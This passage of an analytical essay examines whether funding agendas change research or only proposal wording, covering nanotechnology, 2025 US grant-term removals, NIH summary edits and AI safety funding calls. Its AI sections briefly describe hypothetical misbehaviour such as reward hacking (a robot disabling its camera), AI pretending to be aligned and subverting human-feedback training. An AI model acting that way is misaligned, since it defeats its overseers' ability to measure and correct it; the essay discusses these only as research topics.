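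Shared equipment could change research more than a single-project grant does, because it lets people try experiments without buying the instruments. It also lasts longer than most grants. But a group can use a better microscope to continue its old research, so counts of users don't show how many changed direction.

The best example of new people entering a topic comes from cancer research. In 2004 the National Cancer Institute launched its Alliance for Nanotechnology in Cancer, which Kulkarni says had $144 million for its first five years. The National Academies report that a number of the researchers the Alliance funded had never had NIH money before, and that the Alliance connected engineers and materials scientists with biomedical researchers. Some of the technologies had reached clinical trials by 2013, so the researchers had done more than reword their proposals.

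Even here, it is unclear how much of the change the initiative caused. The cancer institute had decided that nanotechnology could help its work before the initiative existed, so it might have funded a smaller version anyway. Some of the newcomers may also have been moving towards medicine already, which is the same selection problem as with ARPA-E's recruits.

The initiative seems to have done less to change how the agencies worked. Its plans listed major collaborations between agencies, but the National Research Council saw little sign of common strategic planning or of researchers sharing results before publication. The NSF offered one-year grants of up to $100,000 for untested ideas. These grants were probably a good way to draw people into new topics, but the NSF awarded very few.

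### After US funding began to fall

By 2019 the president's request for the initiative had fallen to $1.4 billion, and funding had ended for most of the multidisciplinary centres. In *Updating a Search Strategy to Track Emerging Nanotechnologies* (2019), Wang, Porter and colleagues asked whether publications had declined too. They searched the Web of Science, a large index of research papers, for words beginning with "nano", for technical terms such as "quantum dot" and "graphene", and for papers in nanoscience journals. They found about 2.2 million papers from 1991 to 2017.

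Annual output rose 120%, from 98,427 papers in 2007 to 216,459 in 2017. The number of papers with American authors rose 59%, though its growth was slowing. China published the most papers. Some of the increase came from the index covering more journals. The effects of a funding cut in the mid-2010s might also not have fully appeared in papers by 2017.

The mix of research also changed. The share of papers in chemistry rose from 36% to 44%, while the share in physics fell from 39% to 28%. Wang and colleagues used software to identify terms that were new, persistent and growing quickly between 2013 and 2017. Most concerned energy (such as sodium-ion batteries) or two-dimensional materials (such as black phosphorus). Hardly any were biological, despite the money for cancer research, and none was about molecular manufacturing.

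These topics count against the strongest version of the capture claim, in which researchers went on doing what they had done in 1999. But they don't show that the initiative caused the change. Demand for better batteries would have attracted chemists anyway, and much of the growth was in countries where the US government doesn't fund research, although the international funding race may have given the initiative some influence there. The fall in reported US spending is also hard to interpret, since agencies could lower the figure by classifying fewer of their existing projects as nanotechnology.

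The same data could be used to test for relabelling. In most of the technical searches, only about half of the papers also had a word beginning with "nano" in the title, abstract or keywords. One could track the share of papers using such a word within a fixed set of techniques that were already common in 1995. If that share jumped after 2000 while the techniques and materials stayed the same, it would suggest scientists were changing their vocabulary more than their research.

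A fall in the share would not mean that scientists had left the field, since they may have dropped the word "nanotechnology" as easily as they had picked it up. Harper recalls in *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?* that the label faded while the useful parts of the field survived as tools, materials and standards.

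## Changed wording in US grant proposals

Since January 2025, many applicants for US federal grants have removed terms, such as "diversity" and "climate change", that they think will count against them. A fall in the use of "climate change" in proposals is therefore weak evidence that scientists have stopped studying it. Applicants had earlier added the term "nanotechnology" to their proposals, and that was also weak evidence of a change in their research.

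### Who ordered what

In January 2025 President Trump issued executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs and what the orders called "gender ideology". The orders directed agencies to review and terminate related grants, according to Midpage's *Thakur v. Trump* (2025), a summary of a lawsuit by University of California researchers.

The clearest official instruction about wording came from the NIH in March 2025. If an award contained DEI language but did not support DEI activities, officials were to request a new version with "the DEI language removed". *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) quotes this guidance from a legal complaint. A federal court threw out the guidance that June, but in December the NIH introduced software to search applications for particular terms.

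Government Executive's *‘Highly problematic for a thousand reasons’* (2026) reports that NIH staff did not receive a list of those terms, so some compiled their own from grants that had run into trouble. One program director said that if the software picked up "diverse perspectives", staff had to justify the word or the researcher had to change the phrase to something like "various perspectives".

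Agencies also searched for words when deciding which grants to cancel. Higher Ed Dive reports that four of them, including the NIH and the NSF, told a court in 2026 that they had used keyword lists and general criteria instead of assessing each grant. The government argued that the First Amendment doesn't apply to competitively awarded grants, according to Law360's *DOJ Seeks To Beat UC Researchers' Challenge Of Grant Axings*. In November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal over grants from the NSF and the National Endowment for the Humanities. The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026) reports that this left in place a ruling that those cuts probably violated the First Amendment.

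The word lists came from several places, and the best known was not an agency's.

| List | Who compiled it | Who used it | Climate terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix to a Senate report, October 2024 | Senate committee staff | The NSF, to cancel grants | Includes "climate change" |
| New York Times list, early 2025 | Journalists | Academics studying changes in wording | Includes "climate crisis" but not "climate change" |
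| Agricultural Research Service memo, March 2025 | Agency managers, whose memo leaked | Staff preparing agreements and contracts | About a third of 100-plus terms |
| NIH screening software, from December 2025 | The NIH | Staff reviewing grants | Staff report trouble with "climate change" |

*Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) compares the first two lists. An applicant who relied on the newspaper's list would have missed a term on the list the NSF used. Scienceline's *Many scientists are worried. They’re also annoyed* (2025) reports that the NSF says it has no prescribed list of words to avoid. That may be true of its advice to applicants, but the agency did search for words when cancelling grants.

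### The fall in "climate change"

In 2026 Grist counted 889 NSF grants from 2023 whose titles or abstracts mentioned "climate change", and 148 from 2025. Grist calls this a 77% fall, but the two figures give 83%. The count leaves out proposals that the NSF didn't fund, though some reports describe the phrase as vanishing from proposals.

Grist doesn't give the total number of grants, so part of the fall in those mentioning climate change could reflect fewer grants on every subject. Government Executive cites an estimate that science agencies' spending on project grants fell 24% between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. If the number of NSF grants had fallen by the same proportion, we would expect about 676 to mention climate change. The actual number was 78% lower, so a general decline of this size would explain only a small part of the fall.

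The rest could have several causes. The number of new grants that name climate change is

N = P × s × w

where P is the number of proposals on the subject, s is the share the NSF funds, and w is the share of the funded projects that use the phrase. Fewer proposals would lower P, more rejections would lower s, and rewording would lower w. N fell to 17% of its 2023 level. Rewording alone could explain this if w had fallen by 83%, but so could a fall of 45% in each of the three, since 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 is also about 0.17. In the second case, the number of funded climate projects would have fallen by 70%, whereas in the first it would not have changed at all.

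Cancelled awards are a fourth possible explanation. Rohner and colleagues cite a report that the NSF had cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants by January 2026. But cancelling a 2023 grant in 2025 doesn't reduce the number of new grants in 2025. If cancelled grants disappeared from the records, the 2023 figure would be lower and the fall would look smaller. Cancellations probably matter more because other researchers may reword a proposal, or not submit one, after seeing a colleague lose a grant.

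Grist attributes part of the fall to NSF staff approving fewer climate grants. It also cites increased use of the phrase "extreme weather" as a sign of rewording. This is reasonable evidence of some rewording, but Grist reports the increase as a percentage. If few grants used the phrase to begin with, a large percentage increase could account for only a handful of the 741 missing grants.

The 2023 figure may also include some earlier relabelling. A scientist at the Agriculture Department told Grist that a project on growing plants without soil had little to do with climate change and carried the climate label only to satisfy the Biden administration. The Trump administration then eliminated it along with other projects with that label. If NSF applicants had also added climate wording to satisfy the Biden administration, some of the fall would come from applicants dropping a label that never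 described their work.

### Grants that passed without the phrase

Trent Ford, the Illinois state climatologist, told Grist that he now writes "weather extremes" or "weather variability" in proposals. He has seen grants that are obviously about the effects of climate change, but never mention it, "get through with no problem". In late 2024 his team applied to the NSF for a grant to study how climate conditions could affect Midwestern farming. The agency liked the proposal but asked the team to remove a line about consulting a diverse group of farmers and to confirm that they would talk to "all American farmers". The team did both, and the NSF approved the grant in April 2025.

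The best account of research continuing after a change in wording comes from a graduate student who studies alligator and crocodile nesting and spoke to Scienceline. The NSF cancelled the student's grant, then reinstated it after the student removed words including "biodiversity" and "female". The team has since tagged animals at hundreds of sites in Florida.

These accounts show that rewording can succeed and that the planned work can then go ahead, but not how often this happens. Journalists looking for stories about wording will tend to find people who reworded a proposal and carried on, rather than people who gave up on climate research. Ford also doesn't say how many similar proposals failed.

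It can also be hard to tell whether a team has changed only its wording or its research too. Ethan Roberts, a union president at an Agriculture Department laboratory, described presenting a study of weather and soybean disease as a study of the disease rather than the climate. The experiments could be identical, but a team that no longer mentions climate might also stop testing the temperatures it expects in 2050, which would change the research.

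A less selective survey suggests that scientists respond to political pressure both by rewording proposals and by dropping topics. In 2003 critics in Congress attacked a set of NIH grants, many of them on sexual behaviour. The NIH defended the grants and withdrew none. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 of the scientists involved and surveyed 82. About half said they now removed potentially controversial words from their proposals, and a quarter said they had dropped entire topics. Politicians had singled out these scientists, so the proportions could be lower among those who only read about the attacks. The proportions could also be higher if scientists had lost their grants.

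### The same NIH grants before and after

The NIH renews most grants yearly and publishes a new summary each time, so researchers can compare a project's descriptions from year to year. According to BMJ Group, a study in The BMJ compared the summaries of 1,967 grants and found that diversity-related words disappeared in 2025 at ten times the rate of other words.

Across all the new grants in that study, the sharpest fall came between October and November 2024, before Trump took office. Later editing may explain some of it. Xie and colleagues looked at NIH awards issued before the inauguration whose summaries contained screening terms. They found changes in 23% of those summaries, which suggests that somebody revised them afterwards. A grant's date therefore doesn't reliably show when its wording changed.

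Xie and colleagues also looked for changes in the research. They followed 5,461 continuing awards whose 2024 summaries contained at least one of 235 terms that the NIH reportedly screens for. A year later, 40% of the summaries contained none of them. In the previous year, only 0.08% lost all their terms.

Many of these edits went beyond single words. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had stopped naming a population, such as Black or Hispanic people. In 49, the new summary recast an aim or another part of the study that concerned that population, and in 20 only the wording had changed. From the summaries alone, most of these projects appear to have changed direction.

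Records of clinical trials suggest less change. Among trials linked to projects that had dropped a population's name, 4.5% had stopped early or been suspended by September 2026, compared with 2.5% among trials linked to projects whose summaries hadn't changed. Some trials stopped naming the population in their rules on who could take part (7 of 45, compared with 5 of 105). Neither difference is statistically clear, and few projects have trials. The projects may have changed in ways that will take longer to appear.

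The edits also distorted the NIH's portfolio analysis, because its software sorts grants by their text. Among continuing projects in the minority health category, 99% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in it, compared with 16% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population. The projects that dropped out kept their funding, but in the data Xie and colleagues analysed, they accounted for about a fifth of the apparent fall in minority health spending. Money is the easiest part of redirection to measure, as earlier sections assumed, only if the funder's categories don't depend on words that people have a reason to change.

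Some evidence suggests that economists have changed topics. Rohner and colleagues searched 28,081 working papers from January 2020 to June 2026 for words on the newspaper's list used in discussions of gender, race or the environment. After 2024, the share of papers with such words fell by 2.7 percentage points at universities that rely heavily on federal money, relative to other US universities. About half of the fall came from papers whose main question was about one of those topics, though neither that half nor the rest is statistically significant alone.

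Rohner and colleagues take this as a sign that the response went beyond incidental wording. But they applied this split only to papers that contained a listed word. If an economist kept the same question but removed every listed word, the paper would also drop out of the count, so some of that half could still be rewording.

### Promotional words in proposals and papers

Similar language in a proposal and the resulting paper doesn't mean that the researcher did what the proposal promised. Two studies of promotional language show why. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) examined 901,717 abstracts of successful NIH applications from 1985 to 2020. It identified 139 adjectives that applicants often used to promote their work, such as "novel", "crucial" and "transformative", and found that 130 had become more common.

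Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023), in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, then searched for the same adjectives in 2.4 million abstracts of papers from NIH-funded research. They calculated how often each appeared per million words in each year and compared the trend with the one in applications, using a rank correlation:

τ = (pairs of years that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs of years

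The correlation between an adjective's trend in applications and its trend in papers averaged 0.64. This means that between about 82% of pairs of years, ignoring ties, the adjective became more common in both applications and papers or less common in both. The correlation was statistically significant for 128 of the 139 adjectives.

Millar and colleagues suggest that the language of applications carries over into papers, partly because researchers reuse text. That is plausible, but any two series that rise fairly steadily for 35 years will correlate highly. *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts* found that the share of that field's abstracts with at least one of these adjectives rose from 67% to 93% over the same period. Scientific writing may have become more promotional everywhere. The NIH study also compared yearly totals rather than matching each application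 with its own papers.

Even a perfect match would not show whether the content was the same, because Millar and colleagues counted an adjective as promotional if a writer could remove it or use a more neutral one without losing information. A "novel" cancer drug in the application and a "novel" malaria test in the paper would count as shared language. Their list also includes "diverse", which had one of the highest correlations, at 0.95. Changing "diverse perspectives" to "various perspectives" probably meets their test, and the research would be the same.

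Other words that people removed in 2025 do indicate differences in the research. Xie and colleagues found that the share of Black participants was 60 percentage points higher in trials under NIH grants whose titles named Black people than in trials under grants whose summaries didn't mention them.

*Strategic decoupling between grant and publication language in AI and cancer research* (Wang and Sun, 2026) did match grants with their own papers. A language model scored 400 pairs from China and the United States for broad claims about national needs and social benefits, which were much less prominent in the papers than in the proposals. This is compatible with the NIH result, since papers can become more promotional over time and still be less so than proposals. Wang and Sun conclude that such claims don't determine how scientists carry out the work. However, they scored style and did not check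 whether each paper reported the project in its grant. Researchers might drop the broad claims from a paper whether or not they kept to their plan.

### How to test whether the work changed

Word counts can show which terms in public descriptions of research have changed in frequency, and roughly by how much. If copies were saved at the time, the counts can also show when the changes happened. But if a phrase is missing, they can't show whether a project was reworded, rejected or never proposed.

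A better test would start with every researcher who won an NSF grant that mentioned "climate change" between 2021 and 2023, including those who have won nothing since, and find the proposals they submitted after January 2025. The NSF's public records cover only successful proposals, so the study would need the agency's internal files or help from university grant offices. It could then directly estimate how many researchers stopped applying, how many applied but were turned down, and how many dropped the phrase.

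Someone would first remove the dates from each reworded proposal and from the same researcher's earlier one, and replace all climate terms with neutral ones. Reviewers would then compare the two and record whether the projects asked the same question, used the same methods and drew on the same data. A study of corn yields that ran the same crop model on the same projections of future temperature would count as only reworded. If it now used only weather records from the past decade, it would count as changed.

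Scientists also change their methods between grants for ordinary reasons, so the study would need a matched comparison group of successive grants from before 2025.

The last step would be to check what researchers did, using the datasets they deposited and the citation links of their papers, since they may have cut the same words from their abstracts as from their proposals. Wang and Sun put the usual delay between funding and publication at two to five years, so many papers from 2025 grants won't appear until 2030.

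Judging the proposals would also be difficult. Xie and colleagues' reviewers agreed only moderately when they classified how the aims of NIH projects had changed, but they had just the public summaries. Full proposals would give reviewers much more detail on methods and data. Drafts would be even more useful, because they could show whether a researcher changed the experiment along with the wording or only replaced the phrase "climate change".

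## Philanthropic calls for AI safety research, 2015 to 2025

In 2015, AI researchers gained a small reason to mention safety in their grant proposals. That January, the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run charity in Boston, held a conference on the future of AI and published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Researchers from universities, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and DeepMind signed it. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million, citing how many leading researchers agreed that AI safety mattered.

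Few research agendas have led to funding so quickly. But Musk was already warning about AI in 2014, so the letter may have affected the timing of his donation more than his decision to donate.

Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote a document on research priorities that accompanied the letter. It divided the technical work into verification (proving that a system meets its specification), validity (ensuring that the specification doesn't lead to unwanted behaviour), security (protecting a system against manipulation) and control (ensuring that people can still correct a system once it is running). It also listed questions in law and economics, and longer-term problems with machines that surpass people. Many computer scientists could fit their existing work into these priorities because verification and security were established fields.

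### The first call

The Future of Life Institute planned to spend about $6 million of Musk's gift on the first round. In *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the institute announced that it had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and would award them about $7 million. A later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million. Of this, a policy research centre led from Oxford was to get $1.5 million, and four grants for conferences and training came to about $449,000. That left about $5 million for research projects.

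The extra money came from Open Philanthropy, which was financed mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its staff read the first-round proposals with Dario Amodei, then one of their technical advisers, and decided that $6 million would leave promising ones unfunded. They attended the panel meeting in June and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel ranked among the strongest. This was the first formal call in the field, and they also worried that rejection would discourage talented people from working on AI safety at all.

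The institute also had to spend Musk's money evenly over three years, at $2 million a year. If half of the first year's money went to one-year projects, the institute would have $1 million left in each of the next two years and no projects from that round to fund with it. Open Philanthropy's money didn't have this restriction. Its staff also suggested that some applicants spread their projects over a longer period, and many agreed. In those cases the funders changed the timetable of the research, though not necessarily its content.

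Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the call would have funded the additional projects without its grant. It also thought that some winners would probably have found money elsewhere, but doubted that most would. It gave no reason, but several winners were senior academics with long records of winning grants, and for them the call may have replaced another funder's money. Open Philanthropy didn't consider this a major concern, because it also wanted to build the field. Its account is unusually frank, although the institute's staff reviewed it before publication.

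The call offered an average applicant about $23,000 in expected funding. If AI researchers are as reluctant to change topic as the biomedical scientists Myers studied, a sum this small would mostly attract people whose work was already close to the call's topic.

Small grants may also help explain why deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. On the advice of expert reviewers, the institute told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy thought that this pressure on budgets, together with the length of the proposals, had made applying less worthwhile. Some applicants from leading institutions dropped out between rounds despite having strong proposals, but Open Philanthropy had no chance to ask them why. Companies were also competing to hire leading deep learning researchers,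 so a small grant would have meant less to these researchers than to a philosopher or a logician. The under-representation mattered because most later AI safety research has been about deep learning systems.

### Winners before and after

The table follows six of the winners. They are an illustration rather than an estimate, because their careers are easy to trace and most of them were already prominent or became so.

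| Researcher | Before the grant | Project | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour | AI that learns human values | The same subject, at a new centre in Berkeley |
| Thomas Dietterich | Machine learning, including anomaly detection | AI that notices situations its designers didn't foresee | Anomaly detection, including with neural networks |
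| Stefano Ermon | Probabilistic reasoning with guarantees of accuracy | Probabilistic reasoning with guarantees, for safer autonomous systems | Models that generate images |
| Manuela Veloso | Mobile robots and robot soccer | Robots that explain their decisions | AI research at the bank JPMorgan |
| Paul Christiano | Theory of algorithms | AI that acts as a human overseer would have wanted | AI alignment, at OpenAI and then elsewhere |
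| Long Ouyang | Computational psychology | Software that writes the program a user meant | Language models that follow instructions, at OpenAI |

Ermon is a good example of a researcher who honestly described his existing line of work in terms of safety. In 2013, he and his colleagues published a method for estimating probabilities in very large problems, with a guaranteed limit on the error. In his proposal, he promised reasoning methods with "certificates" of accuracy and argued that self-driving cars and other autonomous systems would need them. The work was relevant to robustness, but he didn't have to change direction to do it. He later became well known for work on image generation, which mostly contributes to AI's general capabilities.

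Russell co-wrote a paper on inferring goals from behaviour in 2000 and also helped write the priorities document, so his proposal would have scored highly for topic similarity to the agenda even if the money had no effect on his research. He has kept working on the subject, but Open Philanthropy gave his Berkeley centre about $5.5 million in 2016, so his persistence is weak evidence that the much smaller grant from the first call had an effect.

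Dietterich told the Future of Life Institute that the grant would "launch work on the 'unknown unknowns'", but his group had published on anomaly detection, one of the main tools for such work, at least two years earlier. The grant may well have given this existing research a new purpose.

Christiano's publications show the largest change in topic. His best-known earlier papers were about network flows and quantum money, and his later ones are nearly all about alignment. But he was already blogging about how to control AI systems before the institute chose its winners, which matching on published papers would miss.

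Ouyang's grant-funded project started from the complaint that programs that write other programs are "truthful rather than helpful". For example, someone who asks such a program for a word starting with "a" might just get "a". In 2022 he was the lead author of OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained to do what users ask. Its aim is similar to that of his earlier project, but the method is very different and a company paid for the work. We can't tell whether the grant led him towards this work.

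Some of the winners didn't intend to change what they were doing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had worked on AI alignment for years, quoted the priorities document in its proposal and promised to "continue our preliminary efforts" on two of its problems. The AI Impacts project likewise proposed to continue two studies and start several more. Both groups already worked on the agenda's topics, so neither was relabelling its work. The money may have mattered more to them than to the professors, because fewer funders supported such work.

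Estimating the effect of winning would require comparing the winners with the about 260 applicants who lost. Open Philanthropy said it couldn't share the rejected proposals, so that study would need the institute's files. The comparison would also bear on Open Philanthropy's worry about discouraging applicants. In the Swedish calls, rejected applicants moved towards the topic about as fast as winners, but they could probably find other funders more easily than someone who wanted to study AI safety in 2015.

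### An agenda with no call attached

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in June 2016 and did not offer funding. Its authors were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané, from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wanted to turn worries about future AI into problems that machine learning researchers could work on using existing systems.

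"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot to introduce its five problems. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster (a negative side effect). If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera (reward hacking). Its owner can't check every job, so it has to learn from occasional feedback (scalable oversight). It should be able to try new ways of cleaning without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

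The paper wasn't independent of the first call. Amodei had reviewed proposals for Open Philanthropy, Christiano had won a grant, and the institute had recommended $88,050 for a summer program run by Steinhardt. Some of the paper's influence could therefore be a delayed effect of the call, or both could have come from the same small group.

Thousands of later papers cite "Concrete Problems", which shows that many researchers know about it and find its list useful. Many also use its names for the problems, and this helps people find each other's work. But citations can't show that the paper changed what its readers worked on. Researchers often cite an agenda in their first paragraph to explain why their topic matters, much as British health researchers cite a Top 10 list for a study they already meant to do. Safe exploration and distributional shift also had their own literatures long before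 2016, so researchers in those fields could cite the paper without changing their work.

The number of citations also depends on how fast the field grew. In a hypothetical example, papers on the five problems increase sixfold between 2015 and 2019, while papers on similar machine learning problems that the authors left out increase fourfold. The growth factor for the five problems is then 1.5 times that for the others. Even this ratio would probably overstate the paper's influence, because the authors chose problems they expected to become important.

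Looking at individual researchers would be more informative. One could take everyone who cited the paper in its first three years and identify those who had not worked on any of the five problems before. One could then read their citing papers to see whether they tackled a problem in the form the paper suggested or only mentioned it.

Some papers would pass that test. In "AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017), researchers at DeepMind built small game-like worlds to test for several of the problems. In one, an agent could reach its goal quickly by pushing a box into a corner, where it would be stuck for good. Side effects are probably the best candidate for a topic that the paper helped create, since machine learning researchers had written little about them under any name.

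The agenda's authors also did follow-up work themselves. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences", published in 2017. In that study, a system learned its goal from people's choices between pairs of short video clips, which is a form of scalable oversight. OpenAI and DeepMind employed most of the team. The agenda therefore had funding even without a call, because some of its authors could work on it in their jobs.

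Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) cites the paper by Amodei and colleagues, among others, for the worry that AI systems could subvert training based on human feedback, and lists "reward hacking of human oversight" as a research area. But Amodei had been advising Open Philanthropy since before he wrote the paper, so the idea could have reached the funder without it.

### The 2025 call

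Open Philanthropy made many other AI safety grants in the decade after the first call, and contributed to a National Science Foundation program. Its February 2025 call for technical research was much larger than the call it had joined in 2015. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the proposals were good enough. It listed 21 research areas, starred the ones it most wanted to fund, and marked others as having a high bar for funding.

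| Group of areas | Number | Starred | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour, such as pretending to be aligned | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Understanding what happens inside a model | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicting behaviour from theory | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The starred areas tend to involve experiments on existing models. The three high-bar areas are more speculative: more transparent kinds of language model, conceptual work on the risks, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Projects had to study large language models or offer insights that could plausibly transfer to them, so the call was very unlikely to neglect deep learning as the first one had.

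Open Philanthropy said that the list was biased towards areas its own staff knew, and was not meant to be the objectively most important research. In a comment on Jake Mendel's post *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), a fellow grantmaker says that Mendel's contributions to the sections on interpretability and theory brought in better proposals. The grantmaker thinks the team would have made fewer grants in those areas without Mendel. The agenda therefore depended partly on whom the funder had managed to hire, as DARPA's did on its program managers.

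The call also made applying much easier than in 2015. Applicants first submitted 300 words, and Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks. It encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply, and offered from about $50,000 for computing costs to $5 million for a new organisation. An easier application should attract more outsiders, though by Myers's estimates it would do little about the larger obstacle of moving to an unfamiliar subject.

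### What the call paid for

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its technical AI safety team gave $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024, and the call helped make this possible. The money went to more than 200 grants. The 2024 figure is $40 million in two recruitment notices, but the increase is large either way.

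These totals cover the whole team, which also renewed grants to existing organisations and started new ones. They don't show how many people applied to the call, how much it awarded or how the awards were spread over the 21 areas. If the call awarded the planned $40 million, it would account for 36% of the $111 million increase. The team also tripled its staff over about the same period and simplified how it approved grants under the call, so its giving might have risen a lot in 2025 even if the call had listed fewer topics, or none.

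Published grants would give an outsider only a rough estimate of how money was spread across the call's 21 research areas, as earlier counts show. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, from October 2024, found $28 million of technical grants that year and classified 68% of the money as evaluations and benchmarking, but it sorted most grants by name alone. A fall in that share after the call would not clearly show that the agenda had shifted the portfolio, because several of the 21 areas are themselves kinds of evaluation and Open Philanthropy was running a separate call on testing AI capabilities.

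The published list may also be incomplete. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) counted 226 listed grants for 2025 across all of Coefficient Giving's AI safety work, including policy. The technical team alone reports more than 200, so either that team made nearly all of the listed grants, which seems unlikely, or many of its grants aren't on the list.

The evidence that the money changed what people worked on comes mostly from the funder's staff. The colleague who commented on Mendel's post credits him with dozens of grants to capable researchers, and thinks many of them would not have worked on AI safety without the grants. Grantmakers are in a good position to judge this because they talk to applicants about their alternatives. But Mendel wrote the post to recruit more grantmakers, and applicants have a reason to tell a funder that they need its money.

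In one case Mendel describes, Jason Gross asked for $10,000 for computing, and Mendel encouraged him to think bigger. After several conversations, Gross and Rajashree Agrawal received $1 million and later founded Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct. They told Mendel that they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. The grant seems to have changed the scale of their plans much more than their subject, and their conversations with Mendel may have mattered as much as any published list of topics.

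The document may also have influenced people who never applied. Another commenter on the post uses the call to help people who want to move into AI safety think about which experiments to run.

It is early for an outcome study. Open Philanthropy was still accepting full proposals in August and September 2025, and it expected projects to last from six months to two years, so many will have barely finished. But the two-stage application would suit such a study unusually well. The 300-word first stage takes an afternoon and probably changes nobody's research, while a full proposal can take weeks. A study could compare people who sent only the short form, people who wrote a full proposal but were rejected, and people who won funding. If the second group moved further towards AI safety than the first, that would be some evidence that writing a full proposal changes people's research, though the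 funder invited the more promising applicants to continue, which could also explain the difference.

The funder's shortage of staff would also provide a good comparison group for the grant winners. In a November 2025 job advertisement, Coefficient Giving said that its three technical grantmakers had to triage proposals aggressively and couldn't investigate all the promising ones. Some applicants therefore missed out for reasons that had little to do with their merit. But many of them may have found money elsewhere, since the British government opened its own call for alignment research, the Alignment Project, in the same year.

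Coefficient Giving's AI teams have since begun to rely less on calls. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post from its staff, reports that many important gaps had attracted no good applications. The teams now spend more time choosing a gap, finding someone to start an organisation to fill it, and helping that person get going. This takes far more work per dollar granted, and they had to close one call to make time for it.

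## The NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program

Open Philanthropy has also funded AI safety research through a government agency, the NSF. It contributed $5 million to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program of targeted grants that the NSF launched in 2023 with a planned budget of $20 million over two years. A learning-enabled system has at least one part that learned its behaviour from data, such as the vision software in a self-driving car.

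If the $5 million was all the private money, the NSF contributed three dollars for each philanthropic dollar. Whether that was a bargain for Open Philanthropy depends on whether the NSF would otherwise have spent its $15 million on unrelated research, and it was already funding similar work. Sznaier's *Safe Learning-Enabled Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) presented an NSF project with almost the same name as the later program. The NSF also had an existing program for research on cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software, such as robots and power grids.

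### How the call came about

AI safety advocates were trying to interest the NSF by January 2022. That month Murphy (2022), in *Action*, asked supporters to answer a request for topics from the NSF's Convergence Accelerator, a separate grant program. Murphy quoted an email from Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a researcher who credited coordinated responses with an earlier success. After a group sent the Accelerator such responses about disinformation, the NSF made it one of the program's two topics for 2021, with $9 million in funding.

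Some readers opposed the idea, partly because they thought AI safety already had plenty of money. One commenter, Larks, expected most of the grants to go to "existing academics in related fields" who could reframe their research as safety. Another, Habryka, thought this kind of funding had derailed nanotechnology, though the evidence for that is thin.

Two NSF workshops followed that autumn. CPS-VO's *2022 NSF SafeTAI Workshop* (2022) describes the first, which brought AI researchers together with specialists in formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to check software. Pavithra Prabhakar, the NSF program manager who presented the workshop's goals, was later one of four contacts for the new call. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), led by Stuart Russell, ran the second workshop at Berkeley. According to CHAI's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop*, the workshop's report would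 help the NSF decide whether to create a program worth up to $40 million over three years.

The NSF's computer science directorate, not the Accelerator, published the call on February 27, 2023. A supporter who announced it to other AI safety researchers wrote that it had taken a year of negotiation and that Open Philanthropy's money had been essential. The negotiations must therefore have begun before either workshop, at about the time of Murphy's campaign. It is unclear how much the campaign or the workshops contributed.

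The wording of NSF's call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), resembles earlier writing from both AI safety and engineering. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2021) begins by observing that machine learning systems are growing in size, gaining new capabilities and moving into high-stakes settings, and the call begins with the same three observations in the same order. Robustness and monitoring are two of the paper's four problem areas, and the call asks for systems that are "robust to extreme events" and for monitoring of "anomalous and unsafe behavior". The call mentions alignment, another of the four, only in passing, as "competently achieving unintended objectives" in a list of possible failures. Control engineers already used the term "learning-enabled", as the title of Sznaier's project shows.

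NSF staff could have borrowed phrases from published papers, so these similarities don't show who wrote the call. But the mixture did let people with different aims support one program. Open Philanthropy classed its grant under potential risks from advanced AI. Michael Littman, who directed one of the NSF divisions involved, told Federal News Network that the problem was how to build software that stays safe as it adapts to new data. "Safe learning-enabled systems" was a small umbrella term of the kind Rip and Voß describe.

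### What applicants had to write

Each proposal needed four labelled sections. If any were missing, the NSF returned the proposal without review.

- "Components" would describe the neural network that spots people, and explain why the robot needs a learned part at all.
- "Rationale" would state in plain language what "safe" means, for example that the robot hits someone less than once in a million hours, and why this matters for the system.
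- "Safety Plan" would list the conditions under which the promise holds, such as the lighting and the robot's top speed, and give a method for checking it.
- "Validation" would explain how the team would test the promise in simulation and on a robot.

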